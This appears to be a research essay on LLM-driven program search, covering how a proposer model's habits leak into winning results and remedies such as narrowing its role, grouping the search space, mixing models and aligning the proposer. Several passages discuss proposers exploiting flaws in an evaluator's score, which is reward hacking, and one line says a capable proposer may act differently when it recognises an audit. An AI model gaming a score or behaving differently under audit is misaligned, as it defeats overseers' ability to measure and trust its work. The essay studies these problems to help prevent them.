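Changes to the weights are the hardest to explain. Safety fell even when the self-generated training data contained nothing harmful. A short round of later safety training raised one model's safe rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause, because a model trained on data it generated should keep its caution along with its other traits. A more likely cause is that long training on coding tasks weakened behaviour that those tasks never exercised.

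The experiment can't confirm this, because the same model wrote the tasks and trained on them. Researchers could separate these roles by training identical copies of one model on tasks from different sources. Suppose the model's safe rate fell by 10 points with tasks written by people, by 10 with tasks from one language model and by 18 with tasks from another. The 10-point drop common to all three would be a side effect of the training, and the extra 8 points would be a leak from the second language model.

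## Ways to limit what leaks, and what they cost

The most direct way to stop a trait from leaking is to include it in the score, so that the loop has a reason to keep or reject it. But people can only score what they think of and know how to measure. The other remedies change the candidates that reach the evaluator:

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the proposer's role | Software makes the broad decisions and the model fills in details | Someone has to build the software, and progress is slower at first |
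| Divide the search space | The model must propose candidates of every type | People must know beforehand which differences matter |
| Mix proposers | Several models write candidates | The models may share the trait |
| Align the proposer | Training changes what the model is willing to submit | An aligned model may leave flaws in the score undiscovered |

### Giving the model fewer decisions

In neural architecture search, a loop designs neural networks and scores each one by its accuracy after training. Language models tend to propose designs that were common in their training data. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces LLMasTool, a system that leaves most decisions to ordinary software.

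The software first extracts about 1,400 reusable building blocks from four public code libraries. It stores each design as a tree, with the whole network at the top and individual settings, such as the width of a layer, at the bottom. At each step it picks a type of change, such as swapping one block for another, and one of three kinds of prompt. The first lets the model rely on its knowledge, the second tells it to go against that knowledge, and the third leaves it only minor details to decide.

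Each search in the main comparison tested 100 designs, with one pass over the training images for each design. The starting network scored 24.2%.

| Who made the decisions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the whole design as code | 28.6% |
| The model planned each change to the tree | 33.5% |
| Software planned, using only the first two kinds of prompt | 34.0% |
| Software planned, using all three kinds | 36.2% |
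| The same, but software also repeated successful changes and learned from past results | 40.8% |

The improvement in the last row comes from better search rules, so it isn't evidence about the model's prior. Yoshimura and colleagues give no error bars for these comparisons and call the process "highly stochastic and noisy", so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Removing the third kind of prompt gave a more convincing result, lowering accuracy by 4.0 to 5.7 points with each of three model sizes. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did slightly worse than the one with 4 billion.

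In another test, where the only permitted change was to swap blocks, the model's preferences led to a worse result than random choice. The best design scored 30.0% when the model chose which block to replace and picked the replacement from eight random options, compared with 35.6% when software made both choices at random.

Leaving less to the model slowed progress at first, but the search kept improving after the model-led version had levelled off. The slow start matters more when each test takes a long time. Fully training one design took between 60 and 150 minutes, so a user who can test only a few designs may do better with the model's first suggestions.

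LLMasTool also can't use blocks outside its libraries, and it doesn't handle the custom chip-level code that some recent designs need. Narrowing the model's role therefore replaces part of its prior with the preferences of whoever wrote the libraries and the list of permitted changes.

Replacing a model's edits with random ones can also remove a useful prior, such as knowledge of which formulas are plausible. In *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a model searches for equations that fit data by editing earlier ones. Replacing its edits with classical random mutation, or alternating between the two, made the results less accurate on both datasets tested, averaged over five runs.

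### Making the search cover every region

Asking a model for more variety is much easier than rebuilding the loop, but it may not be enough. In *LLM-NAS*, Zhu, Zhang and Huang (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for networks that were both accurate and fast on small devices. The benchmark they used lists the accuracy and speed of all 15,625 possible designs, so they could see which ones the model neglected.

With an ordinary prompt, the model's designs covered a narrow range of speeds. When Zhu and colleagues asked for varied speeds and showed the model its earlier results, the designs became faster overall, but large gaps remained.

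They next divided the designs into six groups, mostly by how many 3 × 3 convolutions each contained, because this operation adds the most parameters and usually the most delay. The loop searched each group separately and rejected any design that belonged to another group. The group with four or more of these convolutions received as many attempts as the largest group, though it contains only 265 designs and the largest contains 6,144.

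The table shows how well the resulting designs covered the best trade-offs between accuracy and speed, on a scale where values near 1 are best.

| Version | Coverage of trade-offs |
|---|---|
| Language model with six groups | 0.978 ± 0.017 |
| Classical evolutionary search with six groups | 0.843 ± 0.075 |
| Language model without groups | 0.516 ± 0.155 |

Dividing the space into groups mattered more than using a language model, but the language model still beat classical search when both used the groups.

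Zhu and colleagues could choose useful groups because they already knew from the benchmark what makes a network slow. On a new problem, nobody may know how to define the groups. Groups also guarantee variety only in the property that defines them. If someone grouped data-centre scheduling rules by length, for example, the best rule in every group could still make small jobs wait for days.

A novelty filter doesn't require anyone to choose groups. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes one that turns each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. If a new program's similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.95, the software either rejects it or uses another model to judge whether the difference is meaningful.

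In a test on packing 26 circles into a square, the filter improved the search considerably, while the extra model added little. This comparison was published only as curves, without numbers. The filter compares code rather than behaviour, so two scheduling rules that delay the same jobs would both pass if their code looked different enough.

### Mixing proposers

Different models may have different blind spots. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested this in *DEI* using Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. To collect many good programs that behave differently, their loop keeps the best program in each cell of a grid. One axis measures how much memory a program touches, and another combines its length and survival time.

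In the mixed version, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each ran a search and shared its best program after every round. Every version had about 250 model calls per round.

| Proposers | Grid cells filled | Total quality across the grid |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

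When the searches used different models, a program received from another search landed in an empty cell 42% to 48% of the time, compared with 9% to 35% when they used copies of the same model. This suggests that different models miss different areas. The benefit for the best individual programs was smaller. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best programs beat or tied 85% of human-written opponents with different models and 82.5% with copies, a difference well within the variation between runs.

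The evidence comes from one game with a few runs per version, and versions given the same number of calls may have used different numbers of tokens. Donaghy and Rastogi also contradict their quality figures in one caption, where they describe the four copies as having the highest total, so the share of cells filled is the more reliable result.

ShinkaEvolve uses a mix of models and calls a model more often when its programs improve on their parents, giving disproportionate weight to large improvements. In the circle-packing tests, this adaptive mixing did better than calling each model equally often, which did better than using one model. Lange and colleagues describe the advantage of adaptive over equal mixing as slight in one place and significant in another. Their single model was GPT-5-nano, which is small and cheap, so the mixtures may have done better because they included stronger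 models.

Adaptive mixing can also undo the benefit of having several models. If one model receives most of the calls, most candidates will again reflect that model's tendencies. If the evaluator is flawed, the model that exploits the flaw would earn the most credit and write even more of the candidates.

Many systems already mix models, though often to save money. According to *MadEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve sends about 80% of its requests to a fast Gemini model and 20% to a more capable one. Mixing isn't necessary for record scores. *ThetaEvolve* describes a system that set new records on open problems, including circle packing, with one small model that it trained during the search.

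### When the models share the trait

Suppose a trait appears in 80% of one model's winning programs and 20% of another's. If each model writes half of the winners in a mixed loop, the trait will appear in about 50% of them. If it appears in 80% of each model's winners, mixing will leave it at 80%.

Models trained on similar data often share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models from different companies. A mixture of the strongest model from each company may therefore be less varied than it seems.

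*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that using a checker from a different model family didn't reduce the number of errors it shared with the main judge.

It may be better to measure how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts, since answers with similar structure compress better together. When groups of five models voted on test questions, groups chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method needs only the models' outputs.

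These three studies are about wrong answers, not habits in writing programs. The neutral chains are closer to program search, and in those chains Gurkan and colleagues found convergence in models from three companies.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the point that even a very diverse group can't make up for a requirement missing from a software specification. The same applies to scores, as the false Cloudcast prices showed.

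### What aligning the proposer can change

Narrowing a proposer's role gives it fewer chances to exploit a flaw, but none of these remedies changes what it does with the chances it has. Alignment could change that. For example, an aligned proposer might not exploit the bin-packing evaluator that never checks whether items fit. It might leave a flaw alone even if the designers hadn't anticipated it, whereas they can add a measurement only for a flaw they know about.

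Alignment won't prevent accidental exploits, and the evidence that it helps in search loops is mostly indirect. The most direct evidence comes from the prompt searches in which the models proposing prompts seemed to avoid suggesting hacks.

That reluctance is a drawback when the purpose of a loop is to find flaws in a score. Suppose a willing proposer submits an exploit in 30% of searches against a flawed score, and a reluctant one in only 2%. The chance of ten searches without an exploit is then 0.7^10, or about 3%, with the willing proposer and 0.98^10, or about 82%, with the reluctant one. Ten clean searches are therefore good evidence that the score is sound only if the proposer was willing to exploit its flaws.

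People who test scores can reduce this drawback by running some searches in isolation and explicitly asking for exploits. They can then use the ordinary instructions for searches whose results they intend to keep.

Alignment training may also make a model's proposals less varied. In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote code that was less varied than their training data, and less varied still after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of alignment training. A better-aligned proposer may therefore need more help from the other remedies to explore widely.

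### A worked audit

Before adopting a remedy, people need to know whether a trait comes from the proposer and whether a better evaluator would remove it. They can test both by running each of two proposers with each of two evaluators.

The task is again to write scheduling rules for a data centre, and the trait is running short jobs first. The plain evaluator measures only idle capacity, which this trait doesn't affect. The extended evaluator also measures the average and longest waits. Running short jobs first reduces the average wait but can make long jobs wait much longer, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the jobs.

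Each combination of proposer and evaluator gets 20 searches with equal token budgets. Each search uses a different week of recorded jobs and a different random seed. The table shows how often the winning rule runs short jobs first.

| Evaluator | Proposer A | Proposer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Extended | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

Under the plain evaluator, whether short jobs go first depends largely on the choice of proposer, so the trait is a leak. Under the extended evaluator, the gap between the proposers falls from 60 points to 5, which suggests that the evaluator can remove most of the leak. Some schedules still run short jobs first, because that is the better choice in about half of the weeks. Proposer A had done this too often and proposer B too rarely.

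One search per combination would be much too few. Even if the percentages in the table were the true rates, the chance of seeing the trait only in A's winner under the plain evaluator, and no difference under the extended one, would be

(0.8 × 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.32.

With 20 searches per combination, the 60-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 25 points, so the leak is clearly real. The 5-point gap has a margin of about 31 points, so as much as 36 points of the leak could remain. With 100 searches per combination, the margin on the 5-point gap falls to about 14 points, and the remaining leak is unlikely to exceed 19 points.

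Repeated runs of the same search can vary enough to make single-run comparisons unreliable. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) compares versions of a search for reinforcement learning algorithms. The versions' average scores differ by 0.02 to 0.04, but repeated runs of one version on one task had a standard deviation as high as 0.109. In *AlphaLab* (2026), five runs of a search with GPT-5.2 had a standard deviation of 0.025 on a measure of prediction error. If another model's searches varied as much, one run from each model would have to differ by about 0.07 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

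Large differences need fewer repeats. In *EVIL* (2026), the variation across five runs was generally small compared with the gaps between methods.

An audit also needs to examine the winning programs themselves. In the controlled comparisons in *The Little Scientist* (2026), the best program from each version of the loop scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on held-out data, but programs with such close scores may still behave differently.

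The cost depends on the task. Twenty searches for each of the four combinations would cost $1,600 in total at $20 per search, the budget Gideoni and colleagues used for mathematical problems, and $960,000 at $12,000 per search, the amount Athanor spent on training one assistant. For expensive training runs, people will probably have to audit a smaller version of the task and hope that the result holds for the full version.

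This kind of audit will miss several kinds of trait:

- If both proposers run short jobs first 80% of the time, the gap is zero. Adding classical random mutation or human-written rules as a third source of candidates could reveal the shared habit.
- Researchers may not think to look for the trait. They could train a classifier to guess which proposer wrote each winner, then test it on new winners. Success would show that the winners differ, though not whether the difference matters.
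- A trait may be rare. If it appears in none of 100 winners, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.
- A capable proposer may behave differently when it recognizes an audit.

### What each view recommends

If the evaluator determines the outcome, most of the money should go into the evaluator. In that case, mixing models or dividing the search space is worthwhile only when it finds better candidates sooner, and the proposer's values matter only if the proposer refuses to write something useful.

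If the result is the proposer's prior reweighted by the score, an audit should come first, because it shows which traits of the result depend on the proposer. People can then add the important traits to the score. For traits they can't measure, they can narrow the model's role, divide the search space, or mix models with different tendencies.

If a capable proposer is an agent, the main remedy is to align it. Leaving it fewer decisions and mixing in unrelated models also help. Dividing the search space into groups helps less, because an agent can pursue the same aim in every group.

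All three views support measuring the properties people care about and testing the winner on data withheld from the search. They also leave little reason to let a model make choices that software makes better, as in the block-swapping test. They differ most on properties that nobody can yet score. For those, the first view's only remedy is a better evaluator, the second's is a different mix of candidates, and the third's is the proposer's own judgement.
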